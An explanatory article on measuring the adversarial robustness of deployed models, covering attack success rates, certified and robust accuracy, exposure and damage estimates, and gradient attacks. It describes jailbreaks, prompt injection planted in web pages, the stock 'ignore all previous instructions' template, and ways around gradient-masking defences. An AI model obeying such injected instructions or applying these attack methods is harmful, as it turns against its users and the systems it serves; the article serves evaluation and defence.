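# Measuring the adversarial robustness of a deployed model: exposure, attack success rate and robustness estimates

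## What robustness indicators measure

Adversarial robustness is the ability of a machine learning model to keep giving correct outputs when someone alters its inputs to make it fail. Research on it predates modern neural networks. In 2004, researchers were already finding inputs that fooled the simple classifiers in spam filters, according to *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology.

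Accuracy on an ordinary test set gives little guidance on adversarial robustness, because the test set contains typical inputs and attackers look for unusual ones. Whoever runs a deployed model also needs to know how often people are likely to attack it, how often an attack works, and how far to trust each of these figures. Most of these numbers approximate a quantity that evaluators can rarely compute, but they err in known directions, so a reader who knows how a number was produced can tell whether it is too high or too low.

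### Two adversarial inputs

An *adversarial example* is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a model gets it wrong. In the best-known case, from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) altered a photograph that an image classifier called GoogLeNet had labelled a panda with 57.7% confidence. They shifted its colour values by 0.007, which corresponds to the smallest step that an ordinary 8-bit image can record. They took the direction of each shift from the model's gradient, which shows whether raising that value would increase or reduce the model's error. GoogLeNet then labelled the picture a gibbon with 99.3% confidence, although a person still sees the same panda. *A design of human-like robust AI machines in object identification* (2021) reports both confidence figures.

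Goodfellow and colleagues explain adversarial examples by starting with a linear model, which multiplies each input value by a weight and adds up the results. If each of n values shifts by ε in the direction that matches the sign of its weight, and the weights have an average absolute value of m, the sum rises by εmn. An image of 224 by 224 pixels with three colour values per pixel has 150,528 values, so a shift of 0.007 in each moves the sum by more than 1,000 times the average weight. Random noise of the same size mostly cancels out. With weights of equal size, it would typically move the sum by less than three times the weight. Goodfellow and colleagues argue that neural networks, though not linear, behave linearly enough for the same thing to happen. A model's performance on noisy images is therefore poor evidence of how it will perform under attack.

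Text works similarly, although it can only be changed by whole characters. In *HotFlip*, Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017) attacked a classifier that reads news items character by character and sorts them into four topics. The classifier labelled a report about the South African township of Soweto celebrating its centenary "in a mood of optimism" as World, with 57% confidence. When they changed one letter, turning "mood" into "mooP", the classifier labelled the report as Sci/Tech, with 95% confidence.

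### The threat model and the budget

A *threat model* describes what the attacker wants, knows, can change and has the resources to try. Vassilev and colleagues classify attackers by what they know. White-box attackers know everything about the system, while black-box attackers can at most send inputs and look at the outputs. Grey-box attackers have partial knowledge, such as the model's architecture but not its parameters. Both attacks above were white-box, since they needed the gradient.

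*Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models to Input Sequence* (2026) lists queries, computing power and time as the limits on an attacker. These limits affect the result considerably. According to Vassilev and colleagues, recent black-box attacks on classifiers typically need fewer than 1,000 queries, so a test that stops at 100 queries may produce a much lower success rate than a test of the same model that allows 10,000.

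The *perturbation budget*, written ε for images, is the largest change to an input that the threat model allows. Most image tests limit how far any single colour value may move (the L∞ norm). A budget of 8/255 means each value may move by at most 8 steps on the usual scale from 0 to 255. The L0 norm instead counts how many values change, and the L2 norm measures the overall length of the change. The choice of norm matters because a model that withstands tiny changes spread over the whole picture may be much weaker against large changes to a few pixels (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026, *Adversarial Frontiers*).

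For text, Ebrahimi and colleagues let the attacker change up to 10% of the characters in a document, and their attack needed 4.18% on average. Such a limit assumes that the altered text still means the same to a person. They tested this assumption by asking crowd workers to classify news items. Median accuracy was 87.49% on the original items and 85.71% on the altered ones, so the changes had little effect on how well people classified them.

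An attack success rate has no clear meaning without a threat model. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI systems that act in the physical world, warns against comparing success rates directly across threat models or attackers' objectives. According to *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), testing one fixed perturbation against one fixed defence does not justify claiming robustness to an attacker who knows the defence and can adapt to it.

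### Accuracy before and after an attack

*Clean accuracy* is the share of unmodified test inputs that the model gets right. *Robust accuracy* is the share that it gets right under every change within the budget. Doldo, Everett and colleagues (2025) note in *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* that checking this is in general computationally intractable. Even a small colour image has too many variants to test one by one. An image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values, and with a budget of 8/255 each can take up to 17 settings, so the number of possible variants can run to about 3,780 digits.

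Evaluators therefore run a particular attack and measure *accuracy under attack*, the share of test inputs that the model still gets right. Much of the literature calls this figure "robust accuracy" as well, which is unfortunate because it depends on the attack as much as on the model. Scionis and colleagues note that a high value may reflect either a strong defence or a weak attack.

The *attack success rate* (ASR) is the share of attacks that succeed. Jung and Szyller (2026), in *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries*, count only the inputs that the model got right at first, which is the usual practice for classifiers. On that definition ASR and accuracy under attack carry the same information. Suppose that a test set has N inputs, that the model gets C of them right, and that the attack flips S of those C to a wrong answer. Clean accuracy is C/N, ASR is S/C, and C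 − S inputs survive. Then

accuracy under attack = (C − S)/N = (C/N) × (1 − S/C) = clean accuracy × (1 − ASR).

Accuracy under attack should equal clean accuracy multiplied by one minus the attack success rate (ASR), which gives a quick way to catch inconsistent figures. One of Jung and Szyller's models had a clean accuracy of 84.22% and an ASR of 41.31%, which gives 49.43%, exactly the accuracy under attack that they report. Another had a clean accuracy of 74.41% and an ASR of 7.45%, which gives 68.87%, but they report 66.07%. The ASR and accuracy under attack reported for that model therefore cannot describe the same attack outcomes on the same images.

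The identity does not hold under other definitions of ASR. The OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI* divides successful attacks by all attempts, including repeated attempts on the same input and attempts on inputs the model already got wrong. The documentation of HEART, a software library for testing models under attack, uses "robust" for performance on all samples and "adversarial" for performance on only those the model got right before the attack.

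*Certified accuracy* is the share of test inputs for which someone has proved that the model is correct within the whole budget. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) defines it as the share of inputs on which the prediction is both correct and unchanged by any perturbation inside a given radius. A verifier does not try out changes one at a time; it reasons about all of them together. (With some methods the proof rests on random sampling and holds only with high probability.)

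### How the numbers bound each other

For one model under one threat model, on one test set,

certified accuracy ≤ robust accuracy ≤ accuracy under attack.

The left-hand inequality holds because every input with a valid proof is robust, but verifiers cannot find a proof for some robust inputs. The right-hand inequality holds because a robust input withstands every allowed attack, including the one the evaluator ran, while a fragile input may also withstand that attack if it fails to find a change that makes the model fail. A stronger attack lowers the upper figure towards the true value, and a better verifier raises the lower figure towards it.

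A hypothetical classifier labels 940 of 1,000 test inputs correctly. An evaluator tries random noise, a weak attack and a strong attack on it, all within the same budget, and then runs a verifier.

| Measurement | Inputs flipped | Inputs left or proved | Share of 1,000 | ASR among the 940 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack (clean accuracy) | – | 940 | 94.0% | – |
| Random noise | 20 | 920 | 92.0% | 2.1% |
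| Weak attack | 282 | 658 | 65.8% | 30.0% |
| Strong attack | 470 | 470 | 47.0% | 50.0% |
| Verifier (certified accuracy) | – | 300 | 30.0% | – |

Robust accuracy lies between 30% and 47%. The 92.0%, 65.8% and 47.0% figures are all true upper bounds, but an owner who had tested only with random noise would have thought the model far more robust than it is. The strong attack did not break 170 inputs that the verifier also could not prove robust, so it is unknown whether they can be broken. If the weak attack had broken 15 inputs that the strong one missed, the evaluator could count those as broken too, and the upper bound would fall to 45.5%.

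The ASR also depends on which inputs are counted. In the same run, the strong attack flipped the model's answer on 470 of the 940 inputs it had originally got right, an ASR of 50%. Dividing those 470 flips by all 1,000 inputs gives 47%, and also counting the 60 inputs that were wrong from the start as successes gives 53%.

The ordering is useful for finding mistakes. If the strong attack flipped even one of the 300 proved inputs, either the verifier would contain an error or the attack would have exceeded the budget. *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (2025) reports that accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, stayed above certified accuracy at every budget tested, as it should. Jung and Szyller note that one counterexample refutes a certificate, but no single adversarial example can refute a statement such as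 "47% under this attack", because it already allows for failures.

Certified accuracy and accuracy under attack bound the same quantity only when they are measured under the same threat model. A verifier working with a budget of 2/255 might prove that 600 of 1,000 inputs are robust. The resulting certified accuracy of 60% would not contradict an accuracy of 47% under an attack at 8/255, because the smaller budget is easier to withstand. The bounds also may not show which of two models is more robust. If a second classifier has a certified accuracy of 35% and an accuracy under attack of 60%, its range overlaps with the first one's, and either model could be the more robust. Even rankings by a single attack depend on the budget. When ε was varied away from its usual reference value under the L2 norm, 17 defences for CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, moved at least five places in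 the ranking. Scionis and colleagues, who ran this comparison, therefore recommend reporting accuracy as a curve over ε.

### Exposure

All the figures so far describe what happens once somebody attacks. *Exposure* is how far attackers can reach a deployed model and how often they try, and it can't be measured by testing the model. *A Few Large Shifts* (2025) combines exposure and performance under attack in one formula. If p is the probability that an input is an attack, accuracy in use is (1 − p) × clean accuracy + p × robust accuracy. If the owner of the invented classifier expects the strong attack, robust accuracy is 47%, and the same model's accuracy in use is 93.5% if 1% of inputs are attacks and 70.5% if half of them are.

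Evidence about p has to come from records of actual use. Vassilev and colleagues report that the identity-checking service ID.me found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its verification steps in the second half of 2020. They also describe a commercial detector of phishing pages that had marked 4,600 samples as uncertain. Researchers found 100 adversarial examples among these samples. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images, and none had used the gradient methods used in laboratory tests. A test with a strong attack may therefore underestimate a model's robustness to the attackers a company meets today.

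The robustness estimate may also be optimistic, because the formula treats attacked inputs as a typical sample, while a real attacker can pick the weakest ones. To look for such weak points, Jung and Szyller deliberately mislabelled 1% of a model's training images, choosing ones likely to lie close to the boundary between two labels. After training, an attack restored the original label on 91.10% of the mislabelled images whose false label the model had learned. The ordinary ASR at the same budget was 36.82%. The two rates are not quite comparable, since pushing an image back to its true label is probably easier than pushing it away, but the gap is large enough to suggest that a test-set average gives little assurance against an attacker who picks weak inputs.

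### Classifiers, chat models and agents

A classifier chooses from a fixed list of labels, so scoring it requires only the right label. A chat model writes free text, and the usual attack on it is a *jailbreak*, a prompt that gets the model to produce what its developer wants it to refuse. Vassilev and colleagues describe one in which the user draws a forbidden word out of keyboard characters, and the chatbot supplies harmful information that it withholds when the word appears in plain English. Such a prompt has no natural ε and no list of right answers. A person or an automated system, called the *judge*, has to decide whether the attack succeeded, and the judge's mistakes affect the ASR.

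Accuracy is still a suitable measure when a question has one correct answer. In *Cats Confuse Reasoning LLM*, Rajeev, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025) added irrelevant text to mathematics problems. According to heise online's *Cats irritate reasoning models*, a sentence about how much cats sleep doubled the chance of a wrong answer.

An agent is a model that also acts, for instance by browsing the web or running commands on a computer. It reads web pages, emails and files that other people wrote, which opens the way to *prompt injection*: instructions that an attacker plants in such content to redirect the model from its user's task. The user of a jailbroken chat model is the attacker, while the user of an injected agent is usually the victim. (Usage varies, and the OECD catalogue applies "prompt injection" to altered user prompts.)

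Attackers of chat models and agents can often try again, so whether an ASR counts attempts or scenarios matters even more than it does for images. Attempt-level ASR is the share of single attempts that succeed, and scenario-level ASR is the share of test scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeds. If an evaluator makes ten attempts on each of 100 scenarios and 50 attempts succeed, the attempt-level rate is 5%. The scenario-level rate could be anywhere from 5%, if the successes all fall on five scenarios, to 50%, if each falls on a different scenario.

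## Exposure and expected damage for a company's model

A company's expected damage depends on both the number of attacks and the attack success rate (ASR). Suppose a model handles ten million requests a month and has a tested ASR of 2% per attempt. If one request in 100,000 is an attack, the model faces 100 attacks a month and 2 succeed. If one in 1,000 is an attack, it faces 10,000 attacks and 200 succeed. Halving the ASR would prevent one successful attack a month in the first case and 100 in the second.

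The company can turn these counts into money by adding the share of successful attacks that nobody detects in time, and the average cost of each:

expected damage = requests × p × ASR × undetected share × cost per success,

where p is again the probability that an input is an attack. If monitoring stops half of the successful attacks and each of the others costs $500, the company expects to lose $500 a month at the lower attack rate and $50,000 at the higher one. The hardest of these factors to pin down is p.

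### When a robust model pays for itself

Raff, Benaroch and Farris, in *You Don’t Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, argue that most companies face too few attacks to justify a robust model. Robust models are usually less accurate on ordinary inputs, and training one can take 100 to 1,000 times as much computation. Their risk model compares an ordinary model of accuracy A with a robust one of accuracy A − z. An ordinary error costs c_n and an error caused by an attack costs c_a. They assume that every attack on the ordinary model succeeds, and that the robust model errs on attacked inputs only as often as on any others. The expected cost per prediction is then

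ordinary model: c_n(1 − p)(1 − A) + c_a p

robust model: c_n(1 − p)(1 − A + z) + c_a p(1 − A + z).

Setting the two equal and solving for z gives the largest loss of accuracy at which the robust model still breaks even:

z = c_a pA / (c_n(1 − p) + c_a p).

If both kinds of error do the same damage, this reduces to z = pA. In an example from Raff and colleagues, a model is 95% accurate and 1% of its predictions are attacked, so a robust replacement must be at least 94.05% accurate. At one attack per 100,000 predictions, the replacement's accuracy would have to be within a thousandth of a percentage point of the original's.

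The assumption of equal costs is often unrealistic, as Raff and colleagues acknowledge. A borrower who receives a loan by mistake may repay it, while a fraudster moves the money out of reach. If an attack costs ten times as much as an ordinary error, the tolerable loss at p = 1% rises from 0.95 to 8.7 percentage points. At one attack per 100,000, even a cost ratio of 1,000 justifies a loss of only 0.94 points.

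The extra cost of training makes a robust model even harder to justify. If all errors cost the same and robust training adds D to the cost of each prediction, a robust model saves money only if an error costs more than D/(pA − z). Suppose robust training adds $100,000 over ten million predictions, or one cent each, and lowers accuracy by half a point. At p = 1% and A = 95%, an error must cost more than $2.22. If z exceeds pA, the robust model loses money whatever an error costs. Both assumptions about attacks favour the robust model, so the real break-even points are worse for it than those calculated here.

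The conclusion therefore depends on p, which Raff and colleagues did not measure. They combined three types of attack with three levels of attacker knowledge and judged how likely each of the nine combinations was for an average company. They considered only two realistic, evasion (changing a model's inputs) with black-box access and evasion with grey-box access. They argue that white-box attackers usually have easier options. For example, someone who can alter a medical scan unnoticed could more easily alter the patient's record. They rate poisoning (tampering with training data) as unrealistic or impractical, and they think established privacy techniques can deal with most attempts to extract data from a model.

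They also reviewed eight supposedly real or practical attacks, most of them from MITRE Atlas, a public catalogue. Criminals stole money in only one, in which fraudsters in China used stolen photographs and deepfakes to get past a tax office's face recognition and obtained $77 million. Raff and colleagues think that stronger identity checks would have prevented much of this without a more robust model. In another attack, researchers found strings that made the antivirus product Cylance accept malicious files. Raff and colleagues think this case does require robust machine learning, because anyone could buy the product and take it apart.

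Eight cases are weak evidence that attacks are rare. A successful evasion attack may leave no trace, and a company that notices one has little reason to publish it. The argument better supports a warning against paying for robustness before estimating p. In a preprint of the same paper, Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2023) make exceptions for governments, banks, and companies whose models become part of other companies' software. They add that once a company has closed the easier routes, attacking the model will eventually become the cheapest option.

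### Agents that read untrusted content

The case for a low p is weakest for AI agents that read text from outsiders, such as web pages and emails. Raff and colleagues left out attacks that relied on human effort alone, such as Twitter users teaching Microsoft's chatbot Tay to post racist messages, but prompt injections often need only a sentence in plain English. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026) collected 15,387 prompt injections from public websites and servers, and 54 templates accounted for 95% of them. The most common template is a command to ignore all previous instructions and return random numbers.

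Prompt injection also makes access easier for attackers. Raff and colleagues suggest requiring a credit card or a cryptographic key before anyone can query a model. This does little against prompt injection because the user's own agent fetches the attacker's text, so the attacker never needs an account. A single planted page can reach every agent that visits it.

An agent can also be the easiest route to something valuable. Khodayari and colleagues point out that customer-support agents may have access to user data, internal interfaces or transaction systems. If an attacker has no other way in, the argument from easier alternatives becomes a reason to expect attacks on the agent. A successful attack may also do far more damage than a wrong label. Google expects more attacks, and more sophisticated ones, because capable agents are more valuable targets and attackers are using agents to cut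 their own costs.

Raff and colleagues also advise changing the system around the model, and that advice still holds. A company that removes an agent's permission to send payments reduces the damage a successful injection can do, even if the ASR stays the same.

### Exposure indicators

A company can track its exposure with six indicators, most of which it can read off from the system's design and logs.

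| Indicator | How to count it | Effect on risk |
|---|---|---|
| Outsider-written input | Share of the model's input that people outside the company can write | More places to plant an attack |
| Access to the model | Decisions only, confidence scores, or weights | More information makes attacks cheaper |
| Attempts per account | Queries allowed before a limit or a block | More chances to succeed |
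| Observed attack rate | Attack attempts seen per million requests | Gives a first estimate of p |
| Detection rate | Share of known test attacks that monitoring catches | Corrects the estimate of p and limits damage |
| Permissions | Actions the model can take without approval | Raises the cost of each success |

*Evaluating the Cybersecurity Risk of Real World, Machine Learning Production Systems* (Bitton, Maman and colleagues, 2021) lists eleven kinds of access to a model. Some attackers can only submit queries and see the model's decisions, while others can also see the probability of each class or have the exact model. Some have no access to the computer system but can manipulate what its sensors record, such as by placing an object in front of a camera. A company that counts only its API users would miss these attackers.

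The limit on attempts matters because even a small success rate gives an attacker a high chance of succeeding at least once over many attempts. If each attempt independently has a 2% chance of success, the chance of at least one success is 18% in ten attempts and 87% in 100. Real attempts are rarely independent, so the chance is higher than this if the attacker learns from failures and lower if the attacker repeats a prompt that the model reliably refuses.

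Permissions are gaining attention in industry guidance. Meiri (2026) reports in *The OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 2026* that the security organisation OWASP has moved "excessive agency" up its list of risks, in an edition that draws on incident data. Meiri also writes that attackers increasingly probe an application's tools and the limits of its safeguards before they strike. Unusual probing could therefore be an early warning sign, although Meiri's post appears on the site of Akamai, which sells a product for detecting it.

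### How often attacks occur

Khodayari and colleagues provide one of the few attack rates with a clear denominator. They searched 1.2 billion web addresses from an October 2025 crawl for 3,963 telltale phrases, reviewed the matches, and confirmed injections on 9,676 pages, or about 8 per million. The injections were concentrated on a small number of websites, as these pages belonged to only 285 of the 24.8 million hosts in the sample.

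Across the crawl and two additional sources, Khodayari and colleagues found only 13 injections meant to steal data, while 157 contained destructive commands, such as one to delete a database table. They found 8,894 meant to disrupt AI systems, mostly by making them output garbage. Another 4,093 were meant to protect personal or copyrighted content, and some of the rest were meant to expose bots. In trials with 13 models that summarised such pages, compliance reached 8% for smaller models reading plain text, but was between 0.2% and 1.1% when the input preserved the page's structure.

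Based on these figures, a rough estimate is that a service whose agents read ten million pages a month would encounter about 80 pages with injections, if those pages resembled the ones in the crawl. About one injection a month would succeed at a compliance rate of 1% and about six at 8%. The one that succeeded at 1% would probably be a prank or a bot trap.

A company should check what its agents read before adopting 8 per million as its own p. The figure may be too low for some systems, because the crawl contains no private email and, as Google notes, leaves out most social media and pages behind a login. Attackers can also place injections where agents are likely to look, such as product reviews or support tickets. The figure may be too high for other systems. At least 45% of the injections in the crawl were in HTTP headers, technical information that a server sends along with a page, and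 an agent that receives only the page's text would not see them.

Google ran a similar search on several versions of the same archive and found 32% more malicious injections in February 2026 than in November 2025. It published no absolute count, so the rise could reflect a small number of pages. Most attempts were simple, and Google saw no significant use of the advanced data-theft prompts that researchers had published in 2025.

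Other records, such as the count of 80,000 attempts to fool ID.me's identity checks, don't include the total number of requests, so they can't be used to calculate the share that were attacks. According to SC Media's *LLM attacks take just 42 seconds on average, 20% of jailbreaks succeed*, the security company Pillar Security found that one in five jailbreak attempts succeeded, using data from more than 2,000 AI applications. This rate doesn't measure how many requests were jailbreak attempts.

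All these counts depend on recognising an attack. Searching for known phrases misses attacks with new wording and flags harmless text. In the crawl, only 43% of the matches that Khodayari and colleagues reviewed were real injections; tutorials and news articles often quote the same phrases. A company that knows what share of attacks its monitoring catches can calculate the true rate. If monitoring finds 40 genuine attacks per million requests and catches 20% of all attacks, the true rate is 200 per million. The company can estimate that share by planting test attacks, but the estimate applies only to attacks that resemble the planted ones.

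Raff and colleagues recommend random audits, in which people carefully check a sample of predictions. If reviewers find no attacks among n randomly chosen requests, the company can be 95% confident that p is below about 3/n. Finding none in 3,000 requests thus rules out rates above one in 1,000, but the company with ten million requests could still receive 10,000 attacks and see 200 succeed each month. To rule out rates above one in 100,000, reviewers would have to check about 300,000 requests and find no attacks. These bounds apply only to attacks that the reviewers would recognise.

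### Key risk indicators

A single p is too coarse for a model that works under varied conditions. Schwerdtner, Greßner and colleagues (2020), in *Risk Assessment for Machine Learning Models*, divide its use into scenarios and calculate a *key risk indicator* for each. Their main example is choosing the vision model for a self-driving car. The method has five steps:

1. Define the scenarios. Each combines a type of ordinary input, such as city streets, with a type of disturbance, such as fog, rain or an attack. It also has a weight for how often it occurs. In the driving example, an attack on a street sign has a probability of 0.1%.
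2. Choose a loss function, which assigns an amount of damage to each output. Overlooking a pedestrian on the road should cost more than overlooking one where the car cannot drive.
3. Run the model on samples from every scenario and store each loss in a large table, called the risk tensor.
4. Average the losses within each scenario. This average is the scenario's key risk indicator.
5. Multiply each indicator by its weight and add up the results. The weights sum to 1, so the total is an average loss.

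When conditions change, for example if fog becomes more common, the company can adjust a weight in the table and recalculate the total without running the model again. The separate indicators also show where a model is weak, which the total does not show.

Schwerdtner and colleagues tried the method on 20 image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10. They tested changes in lighting and viewing angle, random noise, simulated weather and three adversarial attacks, and counted how often the predicted class changed. One alternative training objective made the classifiers considerably more robust to attacks but hardly affected the other indicators. Adding noisy or otherwise altered images to the training data helped against random noise and attacks.

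The final ranking used a plain average of all indicators, but the choice of weights can decide which model ranks higher. In an invented example, model A fails on 10% of images in bad weather and 60% under attack, while model B fails on 12% and 30%. B has the lower risk if both conditions are weighted equally (21% against 35%), but A does if attacks make up 0.1% of cases (about 10% against 12%). B has the lower risk once attacks exceed 6.25% of cases. A plain average over the four groups of disturbances would give attacks a weight of 25%, far above the 0.1% in the driving example, so it would favour models with special protection against attacks.

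### Damage when some attacks are detected

Usual robustness tests count every change within the budget as a success and ignore the chance that someone notices it. Klemenc and Trittenbach (2023), in *Selecting Models based on the Risk of Damage Caused by Adversarial Attacks*, replace the fixed budget with a probability of detection. They define

probability of damage = P(attack succeeds) × P(nobody detects it, given that it succeeds).

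To estimate it, the evaluator runs a set of attacks on each test input and keeps the smallest change that fools the model, because attackers cannot query the detector, which may be a person, and so choose the change least likely to be noticed. Klemenc and Trittenbach fit a curve, once per application, that gives the chance of a change going unnoticed at each size. This avoids having to show every altered input to the detector for each new model. They then average the curve's values over all test inputs, using zero for inputs on which every attack failed.

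Suppose the smallest successful changes to three images are 1/255, 4/255 and 10/255, and no attack works on a fourth. If people overlook changes of these sizes 90%, 60% and 10% of the time, the estimated probability of damage is (0.9 + 0.6 + 0.1 + 0)/4 = 40%. The ASR at a budget of 8/255 would be 50%, because the first two images count fully and the third doesn't count at all.

Klemenc and Trittenbach compared four CIFAR-10 classifiers on 200 images, using three attack methods with eight settings each. Lower values are better in every column.

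| Model | ASR at 2/255 | ASR at 8/255 | Estimated probability of damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline, without robust training | 70% | 100% | 0.76 |
| Engstrom-Robust | 16% | 48% | 0.44 |
| Rice-Overfit | 20% | 42% | 0.43 |
| Carmon-Semi | 13% | 33% | 0.33 |

Carmon-Semi ranks first and the baseline last at both perturbation budgets. Between them, Engstrom-Robust does better at 2/255 and Rice-Overfit at 8/255. A company choosing one of these models would pick Carmon-Semi on any of the three measures. On the new estimate, Rice-Overfit is 0.01 ahead of Engstrom-Robust, but that difference is too small to settle their order with only 200 images.

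The experiment did not include an actual detector, so Klemenc and Trittenbach assumed that a change of a given size goes unnoticed as often as the four models, on average, withstand changes of that size. The scores are therefore only relative. Adding a fifth model to the comparison would change all of them, and a score of 0.33 does not mean that a third of attacks would cause damage.

With a real detector, the estimate would have a direct meaning, but it would still depend on the attacks tested. Klemenc and Trittenbach prove that their estimator is unbiased for a given set of attacks. A stronger attacker could find smaller changes, which people overlook more often, so the estimate is likely to be too low for such an attacker. The estimate also assumes that an attack takes place. To get expected monthly damage, the company still has to multiply the estimate by the number of attacks per month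 and the cost of each success.

### FRAME's risk scores

A company without specialists may not even know which attacks to test. Shapira, Shigol and Shabtai (2025), in *FRAME*, describe an automated system that ranks possible attacks on a scale from 0 to 10. The score is

risk score = 10 × likelihood × impact,

where likelihood combines how feasible an attack is with how often it succeeds.

The company first chooses a type of attacker, such as a customer or an employee, and fills in a questionnaire about its system. FRAME converts the answers on security into values between 0 and 1. For each attack, it multiplies the values of all the conditions the attack requires, such as being able to alter training data or see the model's output. It then takes the logarithm of the product and rescales it to between 0 and 1 across all attacks. If the attacker sees only the model's decisions, attacks that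 need its scores or weights get a risk score of zero.

FRAME takes its success rates from published papers on similar systems. If it finds no exact match, it averages results from less similar systems and gives them less weight. Shapira and colleagues used a language model to extract the results, and a manual check of 50 records found an average accuracy of 0.8. FRAME multiplies feasibility by success rate to get one likelihood for digital attacks, L₁, and another for physical attacks, L₂. The combined likelihood is 1 − (1 − L₁)(1 − L₂).

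The printed formula for impact appears to be wrong. Shapira and colleagues write that impact rises with the number and severity of an attack's consequences, but the formula multiplies (1 − severity) over all consequences, so impact falls as either increases. Subtracting that product from 1 would match their description. For two consequences with severities of 0.5 and 0.8, the printed formula gives an impact of 0.1 and the corrected one gives 0.9.

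Shapira and colleagues applied FRAME to six systems. One ranks product reviews in an online shop, and for it they chose an attacker who poses as a buyer. The greatest threat, with a score of 5.984, was that the attacker would submit many versions of a review and watch which ones rise to the top. Attacks that slow the system down scored 2.849 or less. They then recalculated the scores as if the shop had retrained its model on adversarial examples. The top threat's score fell to 1.795, which put it fourth, behind two slowdown attacks and an attempt to copy the model.

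That fall is probably too large, because the original score already includes a success rate. Shapira and colleagues multiply the score by the success rate after retraining instead of replacing the old rate with the new one. If retraining reduces an attack's success rate from 80% to 30%, a score of 6.0 should become 2.25, but their method gives 1.8.

Three experts rated the accuracy of FRAME's rankings at 9 out of 10 on average. They saw the rankings before judging them, so they were more likely to agree than if they had first drawn up their own lists. The experts suggested adding a question about query volume, because monitoring may detect attacks that need many queries. FRAME is best suited to deciding what to test first. Its scores depend on a rescaled logarithm and leave out how often attackers try, so a score of 6 does not mean twice the expected damage of a score of 3.

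### Legal and audit requirements

Klemenc and Trittenbach wrote in 2023, when the EU AI Act was still a draft, that neither regulation nor research gave companies enough technical guidance on assessing the risk of attacks. Article 15 of the final Act requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Where appropriate, providers must take measures against poisoning, adversarial examples and attacks on confidentiality. They must also state the system's accuracy and the metrics they used in its instructions. The article sets no maximum attack success rate and doesn't specify which attack, budget or number of attempts to test with.

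In 2021, the German Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) published AIC4, a catalogue of audit criteria for AI cloud services. It has separate criteria for assessing a service's exposure to attacks, testing the model's robustness, taking countermeasures and handling the remaining risk. An auditor can therefore ask for an exposure estimate as well as test results, but the company still has to justify its threat model and decide how much expected damage it will accept.

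## Attack-based accuracy of image classifiers

The most standardised robustness test uses CIFAR-10, whose 10,000 test photographs each show one of ten subjects, such as a frog or a truck. The attacker knows everything about the classifier, may change each colour value by up to 8/255, and succeeds if the classifier gives any wrong label. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, counts 98 hardened models with published results on this test. These results are easy to compare because all the models face the same attacks under the same limit. However, each result is only an upper bound on the model's robust accuracy, and it will be too high if the attacks are weak.

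### Gradient attacks

Goodfellow and colleagues made their panda picture with the *fast gradient sign method* (FGSM), which changes an image x in one step:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, y)).

L is the loss, a number that grows as the model's output moves away from the correct label y. For each colour value, the sign function keeps only the direction of the loss's gradient, ∇ₓL, so FGSM moves every value up or down by the full budget.

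In a neural network, the best direction can change along the way. *Projected gradient descent* (PGD) therefore takes many small steps and recalculates the gradient after each one. Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses*, give the update as

xₜ₊₁ = Clip(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(xₜ, y))),

where α is the step size and Clip moves any value that has left the budget back to the nearest allowed one. Suppose a colour value starts at 100 on the 0–255 scale, the budget is 8 and each step is 2. Four upward steps take the value to 108, and Clip holds it there if the fifth step also points upwards. If the gradient changes sign, the value moves back to 106. FGSM is the special case of a single step from the original image with α = ε.

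*Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) gives results for one hardened CIFAR-10 model under several attacks. The attack success rate (ASR) column is derived from the accuracies.

| Attack | Accuracy | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.36% | – |
| FGSM | 60.44% | 30.0% |
| PGD, 20 steps | 52.70% | 39.0% |
| PGD, 100 steps | 51.07% | 40.9% |
| C&W, 30 steps | 52.22% | 39.5% |
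| Any of the above | 49.73% | 42.4% |
| AutoAttack | 48.10% | 44.3% |

C&W tries to raise a wrong label's score above the correct label's. Combining the attacks lowers accuracy more than the strongest attack alone, because they succeed on partly different images. An owner who tested only with FGSM would have overestimated robust accuracy by at least 12 points.

Most hardened models come from *adversarial training*, in which developers attack the training images and teach the model to label the altered versions correctly. A weak attack can make this training ineffective, as well as making test results misleading. In *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025), a model trained on FGSM images at 8/255 was 84.89% accurate on clean images and 0% accurate under AutoAttack. Another model, trained with an improved variant of FGSM, was 51.31% accurate under 50 steps of PGD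 but only 42.43% accurate under AutoAttack.

### Gradient masking

A gradient attack can also fail because the model's gradient gives it no useful direction. Suppose a defence rounds every colour value to the nearest multiple of 10 before classifying the image. Rounding removes a tiny change to a value of 100, so the gradient is zero and PGD has no direction to follow. But a change from 100 to 106 is within the budget, and the classifier then receives 110. Adversarial examples may therefore still exist, even though PGD does not find them. This is called *gradient masking*, and it raises the measured accuracy under attack without making the model robust.

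Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences accepted at that year's ICLR, a leading machine learning conference. Seven relied on masking, which took three forms, and Athalye and colleagues found a way around each:

- Some defences include a step without a useful gradient, such as rounding. The attacker runs this step normally but replaces it with a smooth approximation when calculating the gradient. Often it is enough to pretend that the step changed nothing.
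- Others randomly alter the image or the network, so that a single gradient reflects only one random draw. The attacker averages the gradient over many draws.
- A few run long loops of calculations through which the gradient shrinks to almost nothing or grows out of control. The attacker rewrites the problem in other variables, or approximates the loop's gradient.

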